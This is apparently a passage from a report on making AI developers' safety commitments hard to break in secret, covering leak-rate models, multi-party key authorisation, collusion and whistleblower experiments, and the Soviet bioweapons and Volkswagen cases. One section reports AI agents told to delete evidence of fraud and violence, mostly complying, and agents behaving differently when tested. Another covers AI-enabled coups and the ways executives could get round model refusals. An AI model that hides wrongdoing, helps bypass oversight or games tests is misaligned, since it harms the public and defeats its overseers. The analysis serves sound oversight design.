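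In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) points out a deeper problem with the data. All three cases are secrets that somebody exposed, because nobody can list the secrets that people have kept. The estimated leak rate could therefore be too high. For example, if nine other programmes of PRISM's size had each stayed secret for six years, one leak among ten programmes would imply a rate about a seventh of Grimes's figure.

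The headcounts, by contrast, push the estimate down. Hagen, drawing on earlier criticism by the philosopher Dentith, objects that the size of an institution is a poor guide to how many of its staff know a particular secret. If only 300 people had known what PRISM was doing, the same calculation would give a leak rate 100 times higher, and a group of 20 would have a 4% chance of exposure over five years. Grimes acknowledges both problems. He thinks the true rate is probably higher than his estimate, but nobody has the data to confirm this.

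Dentith also noticed that none of the three people who exposed these secrets was a conspirator. Whitehurst, for instance, reported misconduct he had taken no part in. For an AI developer, this suggests counting the colleagues who could notice a breach as well as those who would carry it out. If 200 colleagues could notice the work of 20 participants, and all 220 people leaked at the lowest rate, the chance of exposure over five years would be about 0.45%, compared with 0.04% for the participants alone.

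A leak may also fail to expose the secret. Grimes assumes one leak is enough, but Hagen lists several that were not. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data, and little changed until Snowden produced documents seven years later. Buxtun tried repeatedly to stop the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. Insiders at an AI developer would have the same difficulty if they had only their word against the company's, so it matters whether there are records they could show an auditor.

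Exposure can also come too late. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim. A developer that skips a safety test to release a model before a rival may achieve that aim within a month.

The model also assumes that a secret's age has no effect on the chance that it comes out next year. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which uses the corrected formula, calls such leaks "memoryless". Inside a company, the chance of a leak could jump when a participant resigns, loses a promotion or quarrels over money. These limitations make the formula a poor way to predict whether a particular breach will stay secret. It is more useful for comparing arrangements, because whatever the true leak rate, a breach that needs three people is less likely to leak than one that needs 300.

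### Splitting a power among several people

Since small groups are the danger, a developer can use multi-party authorisation to increase the number of people a breach would need. Cryptography can enforce this by splitting a key into shares, so that reconstructing it takes, for example, at least five of seven holders.

Suppose there are seven holders and each has a 5% chance of being corruptible, meaning that he would approve a forbidden action if asked. Suppose also that these chances are independent, so one holder being corruptible doesn't change the chance that another is. The chance that exactly k of the seven are corruptible is the number of ways to choose k people from seven, multiplied by 0.05 to the power k and 0.95 to the power 7 − k. To get the chance that enough holders are corruptible to misuse the key, we add up the results for every k that is large enough.

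| Approvals needed, out of seven | Chance that enough holders are corruptible | Absent holders who would block a legitimate action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7 |
| 2 | 4.4% | 6 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 5 |
| 4 | 0.02% | 4 |
| 5 | 6 in a million | 3 |

If any one holder can act alone, seven holders are much riskier than one because there are seven people to try. Each extra approval required then reduces the risk sharply, but also makes the key easier to lose or block. If five of the seven must approve, three who are ill or stubborn can prevent the key from being used.

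A single key at the top of the internet's domain name system lets computers confirm that nobody has altered the addresses they look up. Staff and volunteers use this key at formal ceremonies. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020), which sets out the procedures for managing the key, assumes that 5% of the trusted people are dishonest and aims for a probability below one in a million that a group of them could collude to use or recover the key.

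Activating the hardware that holds the key requires three of seven "crypto officers", who keep the keys to safe deposit boxes. The table shows that this rule alone would miss the target by a factor of several thousand. But a group would need seven people in all, because it would also need one of the two people who control the first safe, one of the two who control the second, a ceremony administrator and an internal witness. If there were only one administrator and one witness, the chance of enough dishonest people in every role would be about 9 in 100 million. If the company had four people eligible for each of those two roles, the chance would rise to slightly over one in a million, because a plotter would have more people to approach. Recovering a lost key from backup requires five of a different seven people, and others who control access to the encrypted copy.

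The 5% is an assumption, and IANA gives no survey or record of past dishonesty to support it. Publishing the figure is still useful, because an outsider can substitute her own. If she thinks 10% is more realistic, the chance of finding three corruptible crypto officers rises from 0.4% to about 2.6%.

AI developers could use a similar ceremony for rare and irreversible acts, such as publishing a model's weights. It would be harder to use for everyday work. IANA's procedures allow 30 days' notice to arrange a ceremony, but engineers at a developer may need to handle model weights many times a day.

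### When one executive controls every holder

The arithmetic depends heavily on whether the people involved are independent of one another. The root key's rules protect that independence by requiring holders who do not answer to the same people. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the crypto officers and the holders of recovery shares to come from separate organisations unaffiliated with the companies that run the system. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, candidates put themselves forward from the wider internet community, and anyone directly affiliated with those companies is ineligible. Other rules stop a trusted person from holding two roles and bar auditors from sharing control of the key.

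Now suppose an AI developer's chief executive appoints all seven holders, sets their pay and can dismiss them. There is a 10% chance that he will want a secret breach. If he does, each holder has a 50% chance of going along with him, and if he doesn't, none of them will misuse the key. Each holder still has a 5% chance of taking part, as before. But the chance that at least three take part is now about 7.7%, and the chance that at least five do is about 2.3%, which is nearly 4,000 times the figure for independent holders.

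Raising the threshold helps much less in this case, because the chief executive's decision puts pressure on everyone at once. If he has chosen seven people who would all obey him, the risk is 10% whether the rule requires one approval or seven. Holders can also lose their independence in other ways, such as by all owning shares that would rise in value after an early release.

A developer that advertises only a "five of seven" rule hasn't disclosed enough for an outsider to judge the rule. The outsider also needs to know who chose the seven people, who pays them and who can replace them. Much of this is in contracts and organisation charts, which she can check without reading any code.

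### Who should employ the checker

A related problem arises when a company pays one employee to check on another. Tirole (1985) analyses an organisation with three levels in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the working-paper version of a model published the following year. An agent at the bottom does the work, and nobody can directly observe his effort. A supervisor in the middle sees some evidence of that effort and reports on it to the principal at the top, who sees the report but not the evidence.

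In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample. The owner sees only that the parts arrive. If the engineer and the worker can't make private deals, the owner can solve this problem cheaply by paying the engineer a fixed wage, which gives him no reason to lie, and basing the worker's pay on the engineer's reports. She then knows as much as if she had inspected the parts herself.

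Private deals, which Tirole calls hidden transfers, change this. The worker loses money whenever the engineer reports a fault, so the worker can offer him part of that money to keep quiet. Both are better off if the engineer reports fewer faults than he found, whatever the owner offers for an honest report. In this extreme case the engineer is useless to the owner, who would do better not to hire him.

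Tirole points out that the owner can do better if she later observes something related to the truth, such as how often the parts break, because she can then make the engineer's pay depend on it. A developer could similarly hold back part of a safety officer's pay for several years and cancel it if an accident showed that his reports were false. But this does not help with a breach that never causes a visible accident.

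Tirole expects that most hidden transfers do not involve money. He cites studies of French organisations by the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen usually sided with their workers and that managers struggled to get reliable information from them. At an AI developer, a transfer might be a promotion, a friendly reference or an invitation to work on the most interesting project.

In a secret breach, the agent is the executive who might order it, the supervisor is whoever checks on him, and the principal is the board or the public. Many companies give this executive power over the checker's salary and career, so he can reward silence with an ordinary pay rise instead of a hidden payment. The model implies that somebody else should hire the checker, set his pay and decide whether he stays.

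Who chooses the reviewers matters more than who pays them. California's Attorney General, for example, can choose and hire experts to review certain transactions at OpenAI's expense. An audit firm has more reason to please the developer if the developer selected it and it hopes to be hired again next year.

Tirole also argues that long relationships make collusion easier, since two people who expect to deal with each other for years can repay favours. He suggests this is one reason for using consulting firms and for moving civil servants between posts. It is also a reason to rotate the assessors embedded at a developer, but an assessor who leaves after six months may only just have learned where to look. One compromise is to keep a permanent team and have newcomers recheck a random sample of its work.

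Larger penalties don't solve the problem by themselves. If an executive faces a heavier fine for a breach, the checker's silence is worth more to him, so he can offer more for it. The model leaves out conscience and professional pride, which stop many people from taking such offers. Laboratory experiments on collusion give some idea of how often people refuse.

### How AI labour changes the count

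The count so far assumes that people do the work. Executives have always depended on staff who can refuse an order or tell someone about it, and AI systems could remove that dependence. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators have to earn the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants, but that a leader with a sufficiently capable AI workforce would not. In one of its scenarios, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems and directs them to make the next generation of AI loyal to him, without any other human knowing.

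The scenario is about seizing control of a country, which is far more ambitious than bypassing a safety board, and it assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields. But the argument about numbers also applies to smaller breaches. Suppose a breach needs the work of 12 engineers, and each has an independent 50% chance of agreeing to help. The chance that all 12 agree is 1 in 4,096. If AI systems can do the work of nine of them, the chance that the other three all agree is 1 in 8. Asking fewer people also means that fewer might refuse and then report what they had heard.

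AI already does much of this work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) noted that Google was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based these figures on ratings by its own models, so outsiders would need to check them.

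If every change to the release software still needs two human approvals, that rule applies whether a person or a model wrote the change, so a figure of 26% does not mean that a breach now needs 26% fewer accomplices. The danger is that people approve work they no longer read closely, or that the company lets AI systems give approvals too. Stix and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Apollo, warn that using advanced AI inside a developer could let power accumulate undetected. They recommend rules on which staff may use the most capable internal systems and for what, with technical monitoring and human review. They acknowledge that outsiders know little about current practice.

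AI systems can also make a breach harder. Forethought recommends that developers make the systems that do AI research refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert secret loyalties. If a model reliably refused, an executive would again need to find human accomplices. Developers can also record every instruction an AI system receives, which is much harder to do with conversations between colleagues. A model could also report a suspicious request to an auditor, and researchers have begun to test when AI agents do this.

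Whether an AI system would help with a secret breach depends partly on the rules it is trained to follow. Forethought describes an AI system that works as an engineer and follows any legal instruction, even an unethical one. Such a system might help to break a voluntary commitment, since bypassing a company's own safety board is not necessarily illegal. To protect the board's veto, the system would need a rule that mentions the veto.

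Copies of a model also lack the independence that makes several approvals valuable. Suppose an executive has a 5% chance of finding an argument that persuades a particular model to approve a forbidden release. If seven copies are the approvers and the same argument works on all of them, the risk is still about 5%. Seven independent approvers, at least five of whom must agree, would reduce it to 6 in a million. Using models from different companies would help somewhat, although they may share weaknesses because developers train them on similar data.

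An executive might also avoid the refusals by using a version of the model without safeguards or by retraining it. Forethought therefore recommends security that holds even against senior executives. An inspector at a developer that relies heavily on AI would need to count the people who can change a model's instructions, run an unrestricted version or delete the logs. If one administrator can do all three, that person may be able to carry out a secret breach without help from any other human.

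## Experiments on collusion and reporting

Multi-party authorisation protects a commitment only if some approvers would refuse to join a breach or report one. Companies rarely let outsiders watch such decisions, so economists and psychologists have recreated them in laboratories, where they know exactly what each person stands to gain.

### Two people who profit from the same lie

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, put 280 people in Germany into pairs, and each pair played 20 rounds. In each round, the first player rolled a die in private and reported a result. The second saw that report, then rolled a die in private and reported a result. In the main version, which 20 of the pairs played, a round was worth the reported number in euros to each player if the two reports matched, and nothing if they didn't.

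Pairs in the experiment reported matches in 81.5% of rounds, compared with the 16.7% expected from honest reporting. The first players also lied, although they couldn't produce a match by themselves. They reported an average roll of 5.02, whereas honest reports would average 3.5.

Another 36 people made both rolls themselves and reported matches in 55% of rounds. People therefore lied more with a partner than alone, even though a partner is also a witness. Weisel and Shalvi suggest that people feel a duty to cooperate, which competes with the duty to be honest.

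In another version, the second player received a flat €1 per round whatever he reported. Matches fell to 41.5%, so the flat payment removed about three fifths of the false matches. But pairs still matched more than twice as often as honest pairs would, although the second player gained nothing by lying. Giving the flat payment to the first player instead had almost the same effect.

If a developer requires a second engineer to approve each release and pays both engineers a bonus when the model ships, their incentives resemble those of the pairs who shared the profit. Paying the second engineer a fixed salary should make collusion less likely, though the experiment gives no reason to expect that it would prevent collusion altogether. An outsider can check the employment contract to see whether the salary is fixed.

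Second players also seemed more likely to cheat when their partner did. In the main version, five of the first players reported a six in every round, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Of the other 15 second players, only five reported a match in every round. These numbers are small, but they suggest that approvals are less independent when one approver can see that another is cheating. The calculation for seven key holders assumed that their approvals were independent.

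Nobody in the experiment could catch the liars, and the money came from a research budget, so there was no obvious victim. The stakes were also small. Weisel and Shalvi repeated the experiment in Britain and found that doubling the payments made no difference, but even then a pair of sixes paid only £12. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* reports that Wouda and colleagues repeated the main version and found a similar but smaller effect. The 81.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often two engineers would collude. The comparison between shared and fixed pay is more useful because it held in both countries.

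### Making each conspirator fear the others

The players in the die game could not report each other, but members of a cartel, a group of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high, usually can. No court will enforce their agreement, and each member knows enough to incriminate the rest. Many competition authorities exploit this by offering leniency, which cancels or reduces the fine for the first member to confess.

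Suppose two executives have secretly bypassed their safety board. Each will gain $1 million if neither reports it and lose $5 million if either does, so neither has a financial reason to report. If the company then introduces leniency, an executive who reports alone loses nothing, while his partner still loses $5 million. If both report at once, each loses $2.5 million.

An executive is $1 million better off staying silent if his partner also stays silent, but $2.5 million better off reporting if his partner reports. So silence is the better choice only if he thinks his partner is more than 71% likely to stay silent too (2.5 / (2.5 + 1)). Doubling the penalties raises this threshold to 83%. If a lone reporter also receives the $5 million that his partner loses, reporting is the better choice however much he trusts his partner. Executives who foresee these incentives have a reason not to start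 colluding.

Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011) use the same kind of calculation in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* to measure how much trust a conspiracy needs. They tested the idea on 256 students in Rome, who played in pairs as competing firms. In each round the two players could agree to discuss prices, which counted as forming a cartel, and then each set a price. Each player earned 100 points at the competitive price and 180 at the most profitable joint price. A player who secretly undercut the joint price could earn 296, leaving the other with 20, and could also report the cartel before the other player learned of the undercutting.

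In one version, the fine was 1,000 points, but the authority could find a cartel only if a player reported it. The size and likelihood of the fine alone would therefore not have deterred players who trusted each other. With leniency, players still tried to form cartels nearly 50 percentage points less often than players under no law. Some of that gap may have arisen because only the players under a law had read that cartels were illegal. A fairer comparison is with players who faced the same fine without leniency, and that gap was 25.8 percentage points.

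Without leniency, adding a 2% chance per round that the authority would discover the cartel without a report reduced attempts to collude by 16 percentage points. With leniency, it reduced them by only 2.9 points, which could be due to chance. Players with leniency seem to have worried mainly that another player would report them.

This is encouraging for secrets that only a few people know, since an inspector may not find them for years. But the players were anonymous strangers who could exchange only proposed prices, whereas executives may have worked together for a decade. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes a bribery experiment by Abbink and Wu in which amnesty and rewards strongly deterred one-off deals but had a limited effect on people who dealt with each other repeatedly.

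Leniency also works only if there is a penalty to waive. The state fines cartels, but breaking a voluntary safety commitment may not be illegal. A developer would have to create the penalty itself, for instance through contracts that cancel the shares of anyone who takes part in a breach. An outside body would also need to decide who keeps their shares, because a chief executive who took part in the breach would not enforce the contracts against accomplices.

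### Do rewards work better than immunity?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether paying the first person to report a cartel adds anything to exempting him from punishment. In *Blowing the Whistle*, Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2003) had 156 participants in Bonn play a pricing game once, in groups of three, each acting as a firm. Each firm chose a price from 91 to 100, and the firm with the lowest price earned the difference between that price and a cost of 90, shared if firms tied. Before choosing prices, the three could talk online for ten minutes if they all agreed to, and doing so made them a cartel. After seeing the prices, any member could report the cartel, which made its members liable for fines of 10% of their revenue.

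Nine of 12 groups formed a cartel when those who reported it shared the fines as a reward, though in theory the reward should have eliminated cartels. Eight of 12 formed one under fines alone, and eight of 16 under leniency. With so few groups, these differences could be due to chance. The average market price was 95.7 with the reward, 96.6 with fines alone and 93.7 with leniency. Apesteguia and colleagues suspect that some players joined a cartel in the hope of betraying it and collecting the reward.

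Rewards did better in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008), in which 390 students in Stockholm and Rome played the repeated two-player game. The later study of trust reused some of the data. In the three versions with a law, the fine was 200 points and the authority had a 10% chance of finding a cartel in each round. In the reward version, a player who reported alone received the fine his partner paid.

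| Rule | Pairs in a cartel, average per round | Average price (3 is competitive, 9 most profitable) |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 96% | 4.9 |
| Fines only | 58% | 5.3 |
| Leniency for a lone reporter | 26% | 4.8 |
| Reward for a lone reporter | 23% | 4.0 |

With rewards, players reported 118 of 120 cartels in the same round they formed them. Pairs could have taken turns to report and shared the proceeds, but none did. Players had many rounds to learn that a partner would probably betray them, which may explain why rewards lowered prices in this experiment but not in Bonn.

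Both experiments nevertheless suggest that rewards tempt some people to start a conspiracy in order to expose it. Players in the repeated game tried to form cartels more often with rewards than with leniency alone. An insider at a developer might similarly encourage a colleague to bypass a control, then claim the money. One remedy is to deny the reward to whoever started the breach. When Bigoni and colleagues denied leniency to ringleaders, they deterred as many cartels as before, although prices rose. They regard this result as preliminary.

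Neither experiment can show whether rewards lead to false accusations, because players could report only cartels that existed. At a real company, someone would have to examine each report, and an innocent colleague might suffer in the meantime.

Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised the average price, because the remaining cartels charged more. Players could still report a cartel under this rule, but they had to pay the full fine. Some did so to punish a partner who had undercut them. When Bigoni and colleagues removed the option to report, the average price in cartels fell from 5.0 to 3.6. A developer that punishes everyone involved in a breach, including the person who reports it, could therefore give conspirators a way to enforce their agreement.

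### Money, loyalty and public opinion

Many of the people who could expose a breach take no part in it, though they may profit from it. Butler and colleagues studied this with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. A manager and two employees formed a company, and six others in each session played the public. The three first solved puzzles together to build some loyalty. The manager could then break the law, which added money to a fund that all three shared but cost each member of the public $1.

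Each employee had to say in advance whether he would report the manager for doing this. A report cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions the employee also received a $5 reward for reporting, leaving him $2.50 ahead. In some sessions members of the public could send a smiling or frowning face to anyone who reported. Butler and colleagues also varied whether members of the public knew that the manager's crime had cost them money.

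Butler and colleagues found that rewards significantly increased the likelihood of reporting and did not substantially crowd out motives connected with social judgement. The prospect of being judged encouraged reporting when the public knew about the harm and discouraged it when the public did not. Secretly bypassing a safety board resembles the second case, because it may harm nobody until much later. Staff who report it may expect to look disloyal, which is a reason to let them report in confidence.

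Reporting was much easier in this experiment than it would be in a company. A report automatically penalised the manager, so the employee needed no evidence and nobody could ignore it. The manager could not fire the employee, and colleagues could not send him frowning faces.

Rewards did worse in a real workplace. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. He randomly varied whether reporting an absence earned money and whether the report seemed likely to have consequences for the colleague. He found that rewards can backfire, and he attributes this to a moral aversion to being paid for harming others.

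The two results may be compatible, because it is easier to accept payment for reporting a manager who enriches his company at the public's expense than for reporting a colleague of the same rank who has missed work. If so, a reward might persuade an engineer to report a vice-president but make her less willing to report a fellow engineer. A developer could reduce that reluctance by letting people report without claiming the reward.

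### AI agents that discover or receive an order to hide wrongdoing

An executive who wanted to avoid human accomplices might give the work to AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as email and company databases. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes experiments in which such agents were told to suppress evidence of fraud and violence to protect a company's profits. The agents complied in most of the experiments.

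The results varied by model. GLM 4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, always followed the illegal instructions, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking followed them in half the tests. OpenAI's GPT 4.1 always discussed the evidence of fraud and violence in its reasoning before suppressing it. In two cases, xAI's Grok-4 suppressed the evidence of fraud but not the evidence of violence. These companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

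In most cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was covering up fraud and violence. A model's ability to recognise wrongdoing is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse to help. An auditor could still use the reasoning as evidence, as long as the executive who gave the order can't delete it.

A model that complies half the time is also a weaker safeguard than an engineer with a 50% chance of agreeing. The engineer would remember the request and might tell someone, but an executive can repeat the request to a fresh copy of the model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 94%. A developer that relies on its models' refusals therefore needs to send a record of each refusal to somebody outside the executive's control.

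*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that compliance depended on the model, the wording of the regulation and the pressure on the agent. Pressure from the company led agents to break rules. Signals from employees could make a compliant agent break a rule or make a non-compliant agent start complying. The paper suggests that agents may treat a signal from the company as a request for help, and that their training to be helpful then overrides the rule.

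A model's refusal rate under one set of instructions may poorly predict how it would behave under another. An inspector should first test with the instructions the developer actually gives its agents, then vary the wording and the apparent seniority of the person giving the order.

Agents can also report wrongdoing on their own initiative. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes SnitchBench, a test that measures how often agents contact authorities or the media after seeing evidence of great harm. An agent can do this only if it has a tool such as email, which a developer might not give to agents that work on its release software. An agent that contacts a newspaper over a misunderstanding could do real damage, so a developer may prefer to give its agents a channel to an outside auditor.

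The companies and crimes in such tests are invented. If a model detects this, its refusal is weak evidence of how it would respond to a real order. Researchers could test for this effect by running the same scenario with and without obvious signs that it is artificial. If the model refuses much more often when the signs are present, its refusal rate in that version overstates how often it would refuse a real executive.

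A model that reliably refuses to hide a violent crime might still agree to switch off a signature check, because that can look like routine maintenance. If a developer claims that its AI agents would not help to bypass the safety board, the relevant test is to instruct them to do so in the systems where they normally work and count how many comply.

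## Organisations that kept large breaches secret

People often assume that a secret soon comes out when many people know it. Laboratory experiments can't test this, because they last an hour or two and involve only a few people at a time. Better evidence comes from organisations that hid large breaches for years, and from studies of how often companies that commit fraud are caught.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

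In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The treaty provided for no inspections. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) finds that the Soviet government was already violating its main provisions. Between 1969 and 1971 the government had decided to build a new weapons programme based on genetic engineering. A top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to do civilian biotechnology.

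*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts nearly 50 institutes and production plants that worked on biological weapons under civilian cover, besides five military ones. A British intelligence officer who visited four of the sites estimates in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that the civilian side alone employed tens of thousands of people over about 25 years.

Far fewer people officially knew what the work was for. Each institute had a public cover story about civilian research. Staff who saw too much to believe it were told a more confidential one, that they were working on defences against biological attack. Only people with a special "F" clearance officially knew that the programme was making weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with about 4,200 staff, 30 people had that clearance. According to The Guardian (2001), Vladimir Pasechnik learned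 the real purpose of the Leningrad institute he ran only after he had set it up with money to recruit 400 scientists.

Many others must have guessed the secret, and one senior scientist later remarked that only a child could have failed to understand. But someone who has only guessed a secret has little evidence to show an outsider. At the lowest leak rate Grimes estimated, a secret shared by 30,000 people would have an 86% chance of coming out within 17 years, compared with 7% for one shared by 1,000 people.

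Anyone who wanted to talk also had few ways to do it. Soviet citizens needed permission to travel abroad, the KGB controlled communications at each institute, and the state could execute people for passing its secrets to foreigners. For most of the period, no Soviet newspaper would have printed the story.

The KGB also gave staff a reason to keep quiet. All the former weapons scientists interviewed by Zilinskas and a co-author had attended briefings where the KGB told them that the United States was developing biological weapons too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Some found the briefings crude, but anyone who believed them could see the work as defending the country.

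The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme was nearly exposed in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 64 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to review its intelligence. According to the National Security Archive, he doubted that an accidental release had caused the deaths, partly because most of the reports from Soviet doctors were second-hand. In the 1990s Meselson led a team that was able to work in the city, and it traced the outbreak to the laboratory.

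Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists says he revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal documents to show how Soviet leaders handled the secret programme. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict every earlier Soviet denial, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew the idea the next day. After the British and American ambassadors protested in private in May, the official in charge of military industry sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a misleading account of the programme. Hoffman concludes that officials were lying to Gorbachev and each other as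 well as to the world. Foreign diplomats could therefore have learned little from how sincere Gorbachev seemed.

### What the visitors saw

In January 1991, after long negotiations, a British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites. Frontline's *Frank Malinoski* gives an American member's recollections. The 12-person team spent about two days at each site. At institutes with thousands of staff, they met between ten and thirty people. Their hosts had removed the equipment from many rooms, including a two-storey cold store, and gave vague answers about what the store had held.

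At Obolensk, near Moscow, Davis entered a dark steel chamber. His hosts said the light was broken, and when a colleague handed him a torch, one of the hosts seized it and held on for several minutes. The inner door was heavily dented, which suggested explosive tests. The hosts said workmen had used a hammer on the door because it didn't fit. The schedule was fixed, so each delay also reduced what the team could see.

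The visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived, because the factories and test chambers looked far too large for a defensive programme. But when Frontline asked Malinoski what proved that the hosts were lying, he first cited earlier intelligence and what the defector Pasechnik had said. The visit was useful mainly because Pasechnik had already told the team where to look. Without him, they might have accepted some of the hosts' explanations.

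One of the hosts, Biopreparat's deputy director Kanatjan Alibekov, went with the team to all four sites and avoided the difficult questions. He defected in 1992 and described the programme in detail. That year Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted that it had existed. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that in September 1992 Russia promised unlimited access to non-military sites but left visits to military ones for working groups to discuss. Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament, lists five non-military sites that experts had visited by then, although a later answer in Hansard gives the number as four. Russia kept the military laboratories closed, partly by demanding equivalent visits to American sites and arguing over the rules. Under Vladimir Putin, officials again claimed that the programme had been purely defensive.

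Short visits also failed to clear an honest government. The United States let reporters watch it destroy its biological weapons, and in August 1972 four Soviet officials toured its former laboratories. Zilinskas reports that their leader complained of the visit's "superficiality". The leader may have been looking for an excuse, but his complaint was reasonable, because a brief tour of a building can't show that the work hasn't moved elsewhere.

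### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen hid a breach of American pollution law for about seven years without the police state that Soviet secrecy depended on. Its employees could resign, talk to journalists or join a rival carmaker.

In 2006 Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the United States, which was tightening its limits on nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. According to the statement of facts the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, supervisors realised the engine could not meet the new limits and still appeal to customers, so they had engineers write software that could recognise an official test.

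Regulators test a car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds, and the steering wheel hardly moves. The software used the position of the wheel, the speed, the running time and the air pressure to tell whether a test was under way. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the car emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

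The regulators had therefore inspected real cars with accurate instruments and got correct results, but they wrongly assumed that the cars would behave the same way on the road. An official test shows only how something behaves under that test, unless there is separate evidence that it can't detect the test. AI models and companies can also behave differently when they detect a test. If an inspector announces that she will visit in the first week of March, she may learn only that the release process waits for the safety board that week.

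Volkswagen's cheating came to light through people who weren't looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to know how clean diesel cars sold in the United States were in ordinary use, so it paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three of them on public roads with portable measuring equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times, although both passed the laboratory test on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

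The engineers published these results in May 2014, but Volkswagen kept its secret for another 16 months. It blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that did little to help. California's regulator kept testing, and both it and the federal Environmental Protection Agency refused to approve the next year's models without an explanation. In August 2015 an employee told Californian officials about the software, against his managers' instructions. Volkswagen formally admitted to the software in September, and later said about 11 million cars worldwide contained it.

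Nobody has published a full count of the people who knew. In the statement of facts, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors and engineers had designed and hidden the software, and that about 40 employees had destroyed documents as the investigation approached. American courts imprisoned one engineer and one manager. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive until September 2015, has denied wrongdoing, and his trial opened in 2024 but soon stopped because of his health. The evidence therefore shows that dozens of employees took part in the fraud or its concealment, but not that Winterkorn ordered it.

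### How much corporate fraud comes to light

Individual cases can't show how often concealment works. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed them. Detection often depended on employees, journalists and industry regulators, and investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, were not the main source. In the version published in 2010, employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

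People were more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to information or could earn a reward. Reputation generally gave them little incentive, except for journalists covering large cases. Many frauds are exposed by people whose job is not to look for fraud, which suggests that other outsiders, as well as the auditor, should be able to receive evidence about an AI developer.

The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many stay hidden, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest American accounting firms. In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed companies, including Enron, which collapsed that year in an accounting scandal. Andersen collapsed soon after. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully, and journalists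 and investors were also suspicious of these companies.

This was a natural experiment, an event that treats similar groups differently without a researcher arranging it. Suppose a certain kind of fraud is exposed at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies. If the fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among the former clients, then only a third of the fraud at other companies came to light. Under these assumptions, the share detected is the rate of exposed fraud at other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's former clients.

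To keep the comparison fair, Dyck and colleagues counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001, so companies could not have changed their behaviour in response to the scrutiny. The estimates varied with the kind of misconduct:

| Kind of misconduct | Estimated share detected in normal times |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed through auditors | 29% |
| Corrections to accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34% |
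| All alleged securities fraud | 47% |
| Misconduct leading to SEC accounting enforcement | 52% |

Their best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. It averages the estimates for auditor-detected fraud and corrected accounts, where the experiment has the most statistical power. The estimate implies that about 10% of large public companies are committing securities fraud in an average year.

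The method would exaggerate how much fraud stays hidden elsewhere if Andersen's clients were more dishonest to begin with, but Dyck and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000. Another assumption probably makes the method understate hidden fraud. If the new auditors missed some fraud, or if other companies also faced closer scrutiny after Enron, the true share detected is lower than a third.

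Most of these cases are allegations that companies settled out of court without anyone proving intent. The findings are still closely relevant to what AI developers say about themselves, because securities fraud means misleading investors through a false statement or an omission. All these companies published audited accounts and had investors with money at stake, so they faced more scrutiny than most claims about a developer's safety arrangements receive.

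### Cartels and the cases nobody finds

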